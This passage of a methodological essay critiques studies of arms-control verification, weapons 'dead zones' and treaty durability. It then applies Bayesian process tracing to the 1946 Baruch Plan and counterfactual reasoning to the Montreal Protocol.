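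Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but they studied only three settings, chosen for their variety. The 40% figure measures spending, so we can't infer from it in what share of failed negotiations the trade-off was decisive.

Coe and Vaynman also judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said and wrote. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons may claim that nobody could verify it. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. They use internal documents where they can, and these are better evidence than speeches.

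### Twenty-four weapons technologies

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later used the idea to score 24 technologies in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). The list was meant to include every technology that states have used as a weapon or to carry weapons in the modern era. Five changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

One score measures how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, based on the technology's physical appearance, how developers make it, where and how users deploy it, and how fast someone could convert the civilian version. The other measures how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses are hard to tell apart, a treaty needs close inspection, and if the technology is widespread, close inspection reveals a great deal. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and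 expect military AI to fall into it.

Counting the episodes in which states agreed to some kind of limit gives this:

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | 2 of 2: long-range rockets since 1970, space technology until 1970 | 3 of 6: nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| **Wide use** | 16 of 16, including warships, aircraft, artillery and machine guns | 1 of 5: biotechnology since 1953, but not cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006 or space technology since 1970 |

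States limited all 18 of the easily recognised technologies and only 4 of the 11 others. But the 18 cases are far from independent. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe alone covers four of the 16 widely used technologies (tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters). Three more (airships, railcars and torpedoes) count as limited because victors imposed limits on defeated countries. Vaynman and Volpe treat these three as neutral, since a defeated country has little choice whatever the technology.

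There is much less evidence that wide use matters. Among technologies that are hard to tell apart, states limited three of the six with narrow uses and one of the five with wide uses. If those four successes were distributed at random among the 11 technologies, at least three would fall in the narrow-use group about 35% of the time.

That comparison also depends on a close judgement about chemical weapons. Vaynman and Volpe describe chemical and biological weapons in the same way, as specialised weapons closely related to widespread civilian technologies. Yet they put chemical weapons in the narrow group because of their limited military role, and biotechnology since 1953 in the wide one. If chemical weapons moved to the wide group, the records would be nearly the same, at two of five and two of six. Detailed scoring rules do not remove this problem, because anyone who knows enough to score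 chemical weapons also knows that the world banned them in 1993 and sends inspectors, and that knowledge could influence the score.

The Biological Weapons Convention most clearly doesn't fit the theory, because it is a treaty in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it in their favour because it has no working means of verification, and the secret Soviet programme lends that reading some support. But if a missing treaty and a weak treaty both support the theory, only a strong treaty could count against it, so "strong" has to be defined before anyone looks at the cases.

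The paper also leaves out components and general-purpose tools such as semiconductors and electricity, most of which would have scored as hard to tell apart and widely used. Adding ten such examples from its appendix would have made the pattern look stronger, changing the dead zone's record from one in five to one in 15. But states have never seriously considered limiting these things, so under the possibility principle they are not negative cases.

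Vaynman and Volpe support their argument with evidence from individual cases as well as counts. In 1984, for example, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections might disclose too much. The theory predicts exactly these objections, but a government that did not want a ban might also raise them.

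### Combinations of causes in 22 agreements

Whether governments keep a limit is a separate question from whether they sign it. Lippert studies how well 22 European agreements fared after they were made, from the peace treaties of 1919 to the Minsk agreements on Ukraine. He uses qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in the 1980s. Like Mill's methods, it compares cases by which factors are present or absent, but it also allows for causes that work in combination and for several routes to the same outcome.

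The researcher scores every case on a few conditions, lists each combination that occurs, and notes how the cases with that combination turned out. Lippert uses four conditions: whether an outside body helps run the agreement, whether it caps national forces, whether it demilitarises an area, and whether it involves rival great powers. He scores success from 0 to 1 on criteria that include how long the agreement lasted and whether its members went to war. Thirteen agreements score 1, four score 0 and five fall in between.

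Software then simplifies the list. The arms limits of the Western European Union in 1954 and the Balkan agreement of 1996 both succeeded, and both had an outside body, no demilitarised area and no great-power rivalry. Only one capped national forces, so the caps appear not to matter in that combination, and the software drops them.

| Combination | Agreements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside body, no demilitarised area, no great-power rivalry | Western European Union, Balkans | Success |
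| Outside body, no national caps, no great-power rivalry | Cyprus, Transdniestria, Belfast, Western European Union | Success |
| Demilitarised area and great-power rivalry, no outside body, no national caps | Spitsbergen, Åland, Lausanne, Montreux | Success |
| National caps and great-power rivalry, no outside body, no demilitarised area | London naval treaties, Anglo-German naval treaty, intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe | Mostly failure |
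| Demilitarised area only | Two treaties between Finland and Soviet Russia | Mostly failure |
| Outside body, demilitarised area and great-power rivalry, no national caps | Kosovo, Georgia, Minsk | Mixed |

Consistency measures how reliably an outcome goes with a combination of conditions. The four agreements with national caps and great-power rivalry have failure scores of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.6, which average to a consistency of 0.75. Coverage is the share of all the success, or all the failure, that the combinations account for. Lippert's three routes to success have a consistency of 1.0 but a coverage of only 0.53, so nearly half of the success came about in ways they do not describe.

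A small group of cases can easily all be successes by chance. Of the 22 agreements, 13 were full successes, so any two picked at random would both be successes 34% of the time, and the Western European Union and the Balkans are only two cases. The group of four agreements on Spitsbergen, Åland, Lausanne and Montreux counts one arrangement as two successes, because the Montreux Convention of 1936 replaced the Lausanne rules for the Turkish Straits.

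Four conditions allow 16 combinations, but only nine occur, so the data provide no direct evidence about agreements with the other seven. The analysis supports two of Lippert's four hypotheses. One is that agreements fail when great-power rivals cap national forces, and the other is that they fail when such rivals do without an outside body. The same four agreements support both hypotheses, so they can't show which feature caused the failures.

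In the mixed group, Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk have identical scores, but Lippert rates the first two as successes and Minsk as a failure. He suggests this is because Russia cared much more about Ukraine than about Kosovo or Georgia. The explanation is plausible, but he added this fifth condition after seeing the result.

The success scores are also debatable. The peace agreements that followed the Second World War score 1, although Lippert thinks they succeeded mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles scores 0.6, even though it lasted three decades and both sides destroyed every missile it covered.

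Lippert gives the London naval treaties a score of 0. In Vaynman and Volpe's data, they are part of the evidence that states can limit warships, and Coe and Vaynman credit the interwar naval treaties with restraining competition for over a decade. These assessments differ because they use different criteria. Lippert's score depends partly on how long an agreement lasts.

### One pair of talks, several explanations

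Two Cold War negotiations look like an ideal pair for the method of difference. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces and failed to agree. In 1972 they signed SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers. Vaynman has co-written two different explanations for the change. Her work with Coe attributes it to satellites, which had become good enough for the United States to stop asking for inspections, while her work with Volpe attributes it to the rockets.

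American satellites had found the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but an intelligence estimate that year described military and civilian rockets as sharing boosters and launch facilities. By 1971, American analysts could tell the two apart because the Soviet Union kept its military missiles in silos and launched larger space rockets from open pads. On this account, better cameras would not have been enough in 1964, because the military and civilian rockets and launch facilities looked the same.

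| | Freeze talks, 1964 | SALT I, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites good enough to police the limit | No | Yes |
| Military and space rockets look different | No | Yes |
| Soviet missile force close to the American one | No | Yes |
| Deal limits launchers rather than missiles | No | Yes |
| **Agreement** | No | Yes |

Another reason for the Soviet Union to refuse in 1964 was that a freeze would have left it behind in numbers. Coe and Vaynman mention this only in a note, but it is the explanation based on parity that Mahmood favours. The fourth difference results partly from the first, since satellites could count silos but not the missiles inside them.

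All four changed between the same two dates, so each fits perfectly, and adding this pair to a larger dataset would not separate them. Choosing among them requires evidence from inside the negotiations, such as when the Americans dropped their demand for inspections and what they had learned just before.

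## Trace the causes within one case

Political scientists use process tracing to choose between explanations of a single case, such as the four that fit the signing of SALT I. They work out what evidence the events leading to the outcome would have left if each explanation were true. If parity mattered most, we would expect Soviet officials in 1964 to have complained in private that a freeze would leave them behind. If satellites mattered most, we would expect American officials to have dropped their demand for inspectors soon after the pictures improved, and to have given that as their reason.

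To trace causes within one case, the researcher first lists every serious explanation, including the ones they dislike. For each, they write down what they would expect to find if it were true, and how likely they would be to find the same thing if it were false. Then they search the record and raise or lower their confidence in each explanation. They should write down the expectations before searching, because someone who has already read a document can interpret it to fit almost any explanation.

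### Four kinds of test

Traces differ in how strongly they can support an explanation or count against it. Following the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, researchers usually sort them into four tests. The table below applies these tests to Mill Street, where crashes fell after the council put in a speed bump, and assumes that the only rival explanation is the parents' association and its careful driving. The percentages are invented, and the last two columns assume that the two explanations seemed equally likely at the start.

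| Test | Trace | Chance of the trace if the bump did it | Chance if the parents did it | Confidence in the bump if found | Confidence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Residents say cars seem slower | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | Crashes stayed high until the bump went in | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | The firm whose vans caused most crashes rerouted them, citing the bump | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
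| Doubly decisive | Speed records show drivers slowing at the bump and nowhere else | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

An explanation has to pass a hoop test to remain plausible. If crashes fell before the bump went in, the bump almost certainly didn't cause the drop. Passing the test proves little, though, because the parents' explanation could easily pass too. The firm's memo would be a smoking gun. Finding it would nearly settle the matter in the bump's favor, but not finding it would barely weaken the bump explanation, since most firms would never write one. Doubly decisive evidence, which is rare, nearly confirms an explanation if found and nearly rules it out if missing.

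A smoking gun doesn't confirm an explanation outright, though textbooks often say it does. To do so, the trace would have to be impossible under every rival explanation, and *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) points out that one can always imagine another way it could have arisen. The table therefore uses 1% rather than zero.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under another. For the firm's memo, it is 20% / 1%, or 20. The rule is then

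odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio of the first trace × ratio of the second × ...

Multiplying in this way assumes that the traces are independent, so that finding one does not make it easier to find another.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advocate using this rule in place of the four tests, and show how by reworking one of Fairfield's studies, on taxing economic elites. They have since proposed measuring evidence in decibels, so that researchers can add the weights of separate pieces of evidence instead of multiplying ratios. Every 10 decibels multiplies the ratio by ten. Ordinary evidence might be worth 3 to 7 decibels (a ratio of about 2 to 5) and a smoking gun about 30 (1,000 to 1). Their example of a smoking gun is the lame sheep in a Sherlock Holmes story, on which a crooked trainer had practised laming a racehorse. Macartan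 Humphreys and Alan Jacobs start a step earlier, with the possible causal structures of the case, and average over them because they don't know which one produced the evidence.

One objection is that the researcher makes the ratios up. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) shows how much this matters with an invented study of whether elites or weak institutions caused a democracy's collapse. Nine of the twelve pieces of evidence point to the elites, including a secret memo about helping the future autocrat. A researcher who gives ordinary evidence a ratio of 5 and the memo a ratio of 50 gets odds of 5⁸ × 50 × (1/5)³, or 156,250 to 1, that elites were to blame. A colleague who uses 1.5 for ordinary evidence and 2 for the memo gets odds of about 15 to 1.

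López and colleagues prefer counting pieces of evidence to grading them. They imagine a pool of all the evidence a researcher could have found. They then compare how probable a nine-to-three split would be if most of the pool favoured the elites with how probable it would be if at least half favoured institutions. If the institutional explanation gets the benefit of every doubt, meaning the pool is split exactly in half, the nine-to-three split is about 2.7 times as probable under the elite explanation. If every possible split that favours institutions counts equally, it is about 21 times as probable.

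This removes the argument about how strong the evidence is but creates one about how to count it. If the same researcher counts each document as two observations, the split becomes 18 to 6 and the range rises to between 10 to 1 and 136 to 1, with no new evidence. Historical evidence rarely comes in natural units, so I would not trust a count much more than a careful guess.

### What happened in 1946

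The Baruch Plan began as other people's work, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. In January of that year, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, had set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its advisers included David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who wrote most of the report.

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspections alone could not stop a country from cheating. It proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would be left holding all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last stage, and the report set no date for it to stop making them.

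President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American plan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch made several important changes. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources as a first step, and left most mining to private companies. He presented the plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946.

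Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and discuss control afterwards. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

At the end of December the Commission voted ten to none for a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote settled nothing, and the Commission gave up in 1949. (Zaidi and Dafoe place the December vote in the Security Council itself. But the Council had only 11 members then, and the Commission had 12, which fits the count.)

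### Three explanations

People who tell this story blame different things. The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* blames the Soviet Union's fear of losing its own chance at the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues blame terms that seemed to preserve an American lead. Others blame Truman, Baruch and American secrecy for ruining a better plan. These explanations overlap, because Baruch's politics could have produced the terms that Stalin disliked. Bayes' rule needs explanations that exclude one another, so it helps to state each as a claim about what Stalin would have accepted in 1946:

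- *Refusal*: he would have rejected any plan that let inspectors in and denied him a bomb.
- *Lock-in*: he would have accepted a plan under which the United States gave up its bombs early, but not the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which also left them until last.
- *Spoiling*: he would have accepted something close to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which American politics and secrecy then made worse.

### Weighing the evidence

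The Soviet bomb programme looks like the strongest evidence for refusal. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet government put all its atomic work under a committee chaired by Lavrentii Beria (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *On a Special Committee Under the GKO's Auspices*, 1945). In January 1946 Stalin told the programme's chief scientist, Igor Kurchatov, to work on "a Russian scale", according to Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov* (1946). On 21 June 1946, two days after Gromyko proposed banning atomic weapons, the government ordered two types of bomb, the first to be ready for testing by 1 January 1948 (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons*, 1946).

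Stalin tried to build a bomb during the negotiations, but a leader who hoped for a fair deal would probably have done the same in case the talks failed. The United States also went on making bombs while it negotiated. All three explanations therefore pass this hoop test, so the Soviet programme does not help us choose between them. It would have been far more informative if Stalin had not tried to build a bomb.

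Baruch made the veto the centre of his case, although critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that it hardly mattered, because the other countries could act against a treaty-breaker with or without the Security Council. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and rejected Baruch's version at once, as we would expect if his changes spoiled a chance of agreement. This is still only a straw in the wind, since the Soviets could show interest in a report that nobody had formally offered them without giving anything up.

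Gromyko's counter-proposal fits refusal better. Washington could never have accepted disarming first with such weak enforcement, and historians think Moscow knew it. The proposal fits spoiling badly, because a government ready to accept the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have had good reason to propose something similar. Under lock-in, an extreme opening bid is less surprising, particularly one that demanded early American disarmament.

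More interesting evidence comes from cables that outsiders could not see at the time. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from late 1946. On 7 November Molotov suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed two days later. This apparent concession is weaker evidence against refusal than it seems, because Molotov's reason was that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for saying nothing about control. A Soviet scientific adviser had similarly complained in October that the position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Inspectors working under the Security Council would also have been subject to the Soviet veto.

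Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov paid careful attention to their position but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. He reports no cable in which either of them discusses terms they could accept.

Finally, Gromyko said some forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". This is the nearest thing to a smoking gun. But Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", which is what someone who believed in lock-in would say.

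Some of the best-documented facts do little to test the spoiling explanation. Zaidi and Dafoe describe in detail how American politics shaped the plan. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the earlier report. Leading scientists spent much of 1946 fighting over a domestic atomic energy law. All this supports the claim that politics hardened the American offer. But the spoiling explanation also requires that Stalin would have accepted a softer offer, and these facts don't show whether he would have.

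### The verdict, calculated twice

Here are illustrative ratios for each trace. Ratios above 1 favour refusal, and those below 1 favour its rival. The first analyst finds Holloway's reading of the cables convincing and takes Gromyko's verdict seriously. The sceptic gives both little weight.

| Trace | Analyst: refusal against lock-in | Analyst: refusal against spoiling | Sceptic: refusal against lock-in | Sceptic: refusal against spoiling |
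|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb programme from August 1945 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Interest in the March report, then the veto quarrel | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gromyko's counter-proposal | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cables of late 1946 | 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gromyko's later verdict | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **All five multiplied** | **15** | **22** | **0.7** | **1.05** |

If the three explanations start out equally likely, the probability of refusal is

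1 / (1 + 1/15 + 1/22) = 90%

for the analyst, who gives lock-in 6% and spoiling 4%. The same sum gives the sceptic 30% for refusal, 42% for lock-in and 28% for spoiling, so the evidence has barely moved them.

The sceptic has a reasonable case. Negotiators always discuss how their position looks, and Stalin did approve inspections. The cables also date from the autumn, and Zaidi and Dafoe write that the American government had already given up on international control by the middle of the year. What Stalin wrote in November may therefore reveal little about what he would have accepted in March. Gromyko was recalling, forty years later, the thoughts of a man who seldom explained himself.

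The calculation is useful mainly for showing where the two disagree. With only the first three traces, which the public could largely see or guess at in the 1940s, the analyst would put the probability of refusal at 46%. The rest of the analyst's confidence comes from a few cables and Gromyko's recollection in old age. If Gromyko formed his opinion from the same episodes that the cables record, using both partly counts the same evidence twice. Without his verdict, the analyst's 90% falls to 72%. Bennett (2022) reports in *A Seminal Achievement* that Humphreys defends Bayesian analysis on similar grounds, because it makes visible the judgements that researchers already had to make.

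The starting odds matter too. An analyst who starts by giving refusal a 60% chance because of how Stalin behaved elsewhere should not count that behaviour again as evidence.

### Missing papers and chosen historians

The evidence from Moscow is thin for reasons unrelated to what happened there. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that when he began studying Soviet nuclear history, he had little to work from except official statements, vague military writings and information from the American government. Historians, he said, have to look where there is evidence. The archives began to open in the late 1980s, but the Russian state still holds the papers and has its own preferred account. Its news agency, TASS, describes the Soviet bomb as a response to American threats.

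Missing archives weaken arguments from silence. Suppose that if Stalin had ruled out any agreement, there was a 50% chance he would have said so in writing. If historians had read everything and found no such note, the odds that he had ruled one out should fall by half. If they had seen a tenth of the relevant papers, the odds should fall by only 5%. Missing archives also weaken the evidence from the lack of any cable about acceptable terms, which is one reason not to raise the analyst's ratio above 3.

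Most people who cite the Baruch Plan never see the papers and rely on historians, who disagree with one another. The political scientist Ian Lustick warned in a 1996 article, *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, that researchers who use history to test theories tend to pick the historians whose accounts suit the theory. They then treat those accounts as plain facts, although the historian had already selected and arranged the evidence with some theory in mind. This is an indirect form of selection on the outcome, and reading more books does not correct it if they all come from the same school of historians.

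The Baruch Plan has the problem in miniature. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) stresses that Stalin was close to having a bomb and would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or a possible American lead. Summerscales gives more space to what Baruch and Truman did. ("Close" is generous, since the first Soviet test was still more than two and a half years away when the Commission voted.)

Zaidi and Dafoe say that the original plan, like Baruch's version, left the destruction of American bombs until the end. Summerscales lists among the features of Baruch's version that the United States would start destroying its bombs only once the plan was in force. Readers could easily take this for one of Baruch's changes and conclude that the original plan was fairer. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, Baruch is not to blame for the order of the stages, and that order supports lock-in rather than spoiling.

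Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they depend on Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, which they call the most detailed and reliable source and cite often. They used the second edition, published in 1988, before historians could read much in the Soviet archives. For the Soviet side they rely on later work, including Holloway's.

Lustick suggested several remedies, including relying on claims that historians of opposing schools share and saying openly why one prefers a particular account. Both camps of Baruch Plan historians accept that the Soviet programme began before the talks, that the Soviets distrusted a UN in which America had more friends, and that American officials wanted to keep their bombs until they felt safe. All three explanations predict those facts, so the facts can't help a researcher choose between them.

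### Two lessons from the same failure

Hatz reports a warning from Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND against locking in an advantage. The RAND researchers are right that Moscow saw the terms as unfair. *Pravda* asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process, and Truman's own commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the plan asked the Soviets to begin by revealing their uranium reserves and the state of their research, the only two things they had to bargain with.

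But a rival who finds an offer unfair can still refuse a fair one. The lesson that a better offer would have been worth making because Stalin might have accepted it depends on lock-in or spoiling, to which the analyst gives a combined 10% and the sceptic 70%. Someone who expects the rival to refuse might still make a fair offer for a different reason, to win over other countries or their own public.

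Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic. They think clearer, better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement, partly because the trade-off between transparency and security was so severe. They also conclude that a shocking new technology can turn a radical scheme into official policy, but that support for it may be shallow. Baruch's team backed international control only on terms that required the United States to give up little, and dropped it when those terms failed. Zaidi and Dafoe add that public misunderstanding did harm. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal, although scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was public and that industrial skill mattered more.

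Zaidi and Dafoe chose this kind of lesson deliberately. They warn that the whole episode is in one sense a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They advise readers to learn less from the outcome than from the many moments within the episode when officials received information, formed beliefs and made choices. They also warn that Soviet sources are scarce, and that even on the American side they could use only what historians had chosen to study. Looking at these moments is sound advice, but they are not independent. The same few men made most of the decisions, so a finding about Truman's muddled delegation may reflect Truman's own habits.

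If they are right that the failure was overdetermined, that also limits what tracing can find. Stalin may have been set on refusing any plan. It may also be that no American government would have given up its bombs while a war with the Soviet Union remained possible, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, insisted that none should. Either would have been enough to sink the talks. A researcher could find good evidence for both and still be unable to say which one caused the failure. The analyst's 90% estimate that Stalin would have refused therefore doesn't rule out American unwillingness as a sufficient cause, since the Americans might never have made him a genuine offer.

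Tracing works better when the dispute is narrower and the documents survive. For example, it can show whether American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections because of satellite pictures, and in which month. But it explains only why these governments acted as they did. Finding out how often other governments would do the same requires other cases.

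## Estimate what would have happened without the rule

Anyone who says that the Montreal Protocol saved the ozone layer is comparing our world with an imagined one without the treaty. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that claims about the cause of a single event always need a comparison of this kind. He reasons that a study's degrees of freedom equal the number of cases, minus the number of supposed causes, minus one. One case and one supposed cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and a study with negative degrees of freedom cannot support a causal claim. The researcher has to add cases, either by finding other real episodes or by imagining the same episode without the cause.

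Comparing real cases still requires an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. Someone who compares countries inside a treaty with countries outside it has to assume that the members would have behaved like the others if they had stayed out.

Sometimes the imagined case is easy, and we can conclude without a survey that a gunshot through the heart killed the victim. Ranking causes is harder because it takes at least two imagined cases. To claim that trade sanctions did more for the ozone treaty than the discovery of the ozone hole, one has to imagine what would have happened with only the sanctions and with only the discovery.

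### Tests of a good counterfactual

It is easy to invent a past that suits one's argument. The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published rules against this in 1996, and Levy (2015) revised and extended them in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*. Most of the examples below are Levy's.

| Test | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | What exactly changes, and what exactly follows? | "No assassination in 1914" could mean that the gunman missed or that nobody tried, and Austria might have reacted differently to each |
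| Small change | Could it easily have happened? | A few more votes in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, but a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would have needed a different history |
| Consistency | Does the change disturb anything the argument holds fixed? | The economist Robert Fogel imagined America without railways but with early cars, although the technology behind cars would also have made railways possible |
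| Facts and theory | Does a tested generalisation link the change to the result? | Frank Harvey studied the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, and concluded that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too |
| Few steps | How many things have to happen in between? | Five steps that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all happening |
| No way back | Would something else have led to the same result? | An American official compared the attack said to have triggered escalation in Vietnam to a streetcar, because another would soon come along |
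| Rivals | Is another imagined past more plausible? | Without the 1914 assassination, Germany might have avoided war or started one by 1917 |

Philosophers call the consistency test "cotenability", and Fearon considers it the key issue. To refute the argument, a critic has to show that removing the supposed cause would also have changed something else that affected the result. Saying that the cause was bound to happen is not enough. Fearon expects small causes, such as a single policy decision, to pass this test more often than large ones such as nationalism, partly because records often show that leaders considered a different choice.

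Tetlock and Belkin also want the generalisation behind an imagined past to make predictions about real cases that someone can check. Otherwise, the argument rests on a theory invented to support it.

### From spray cans to Montreal

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. Ozone shields the ground from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. American shoppers cut their use of aerosol sprays by more than half before any law required it. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community, whose chemical companies exported large amounts of CFCs, cut CFC use in sprays by 30% and capped production capacity at a level that still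 allowed output to grow substantially.

Then the danger seemed smaller. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC production continued at a steady rate. Its estimate rose from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to 2 to 4% by 1984. Du Pont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980.

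Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs, because the negotiators could not agree on any. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already banned CFC sprays and wanted a worldwide ban, while the European Community had already capped its production capacity and wanted other countries to do the same.

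Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s, a drop no model had predicted.

Talks on limiting CFCs began in December 1986. The United States wanted a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, and the European Community would at first accept little more than a freeze. In September 1987, 24 countries and the Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 20% below those levels by 1993 and 50% below by 1998. Developing countries that used little could delay these steps by ten years.

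### Whether the ozone hole produced the treaty

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* that the ozone hole played no part in the formal negotiations, because scientists could not yet explain it and the delegates relied on models of gradual worldwide loss. The political scientist Edward Parson, who studied the episode at much greater length in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), also rejects the popular story that the hole's discovery frightened governments into acting. He gives more weight to American pressure and to an international scientific assessment, published in 1986, that provided the delegates with an agreed account of the risk.

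The order of events supports them. The main evidence that chlorine caused the hole came from aircraft flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987, and NASA announced the first results about two weeks after the signing. The American government was also under pressure unrelated to Antarctica. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs further, and a settlement obliged the agency to decide by late 1987 whether to do so.

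Still, the delegates may have been thinking about the ozone hole even though they had agreed not to discuss it. Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole made precaution seem reasonable to people who would otherwise have waited for proof. Benedick was also defending his own achievement, and the treaty reflects better on its negotiators if they acted out of foresight rather than fear.

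Suppose Farman had delayed his paper until 1988. This passes Levy's test that the change be small, since his group had already spent several years checking its readings and only 28 months separated the paper from the treaty. But it fails his "no way back" test. NASA scientists had found the same low values in their satellite data and presented them at a meeting in August 1985, so the world would have learned of the hole only a few months later than it did. For the negotiations to have taken place without knowledge of the hole, both groups would have had to withhold their findings.

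If one does, a treaty in 1987 still seems likely, given the lawsuit, the assessment and the American position. A 50% cut is much less certain.

The Antarctic ozone hole clearly affected what came next. On 4 March 1988 Du Pont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that CFCs were the main cause of the hole, and that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March Du Pont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The timing is strong evidence that the panel's report changed the company's mind, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the Antarctic findings and how much to the northern ones.

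### What America would have done alone

The EPA estimated what the Montreal Protocol would be worth to the United States. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the EPA's figures to explain American support for the treaty. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members carry out the Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
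| The United States makes the same cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefits are skin cancer deaths prevented over more than a century, so their size depends on long forecasts and on the dollar value assigned to a life. The conclusion that acting was worthwhile hardly depends on either, because even if the EPA overstated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would still have returned more than six dollars for every dollar spent. President Reagan's economic advisers also concluded that the benefits far exceeded the costs.

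Sunstein compares this with the Kyoto Protocol, for which he uses estimates of $325 billion in American costs and $12 billion in American benefits. He argues that the United States led on ozone and stayed out of Kyoto because of its own interests. This explains American support for the ozone treaty well, but it also weakens the claim that the treaty caused the American cuts, because the United States would have gained $1,352 billion by cutting alone.

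The global estimates are less lopsided. A 1997 Canadian government study put the worldwide costs of phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals at $235 billion up to 2060. It put the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, not counting any health gains.

### Would the early cuts have happened anyway?

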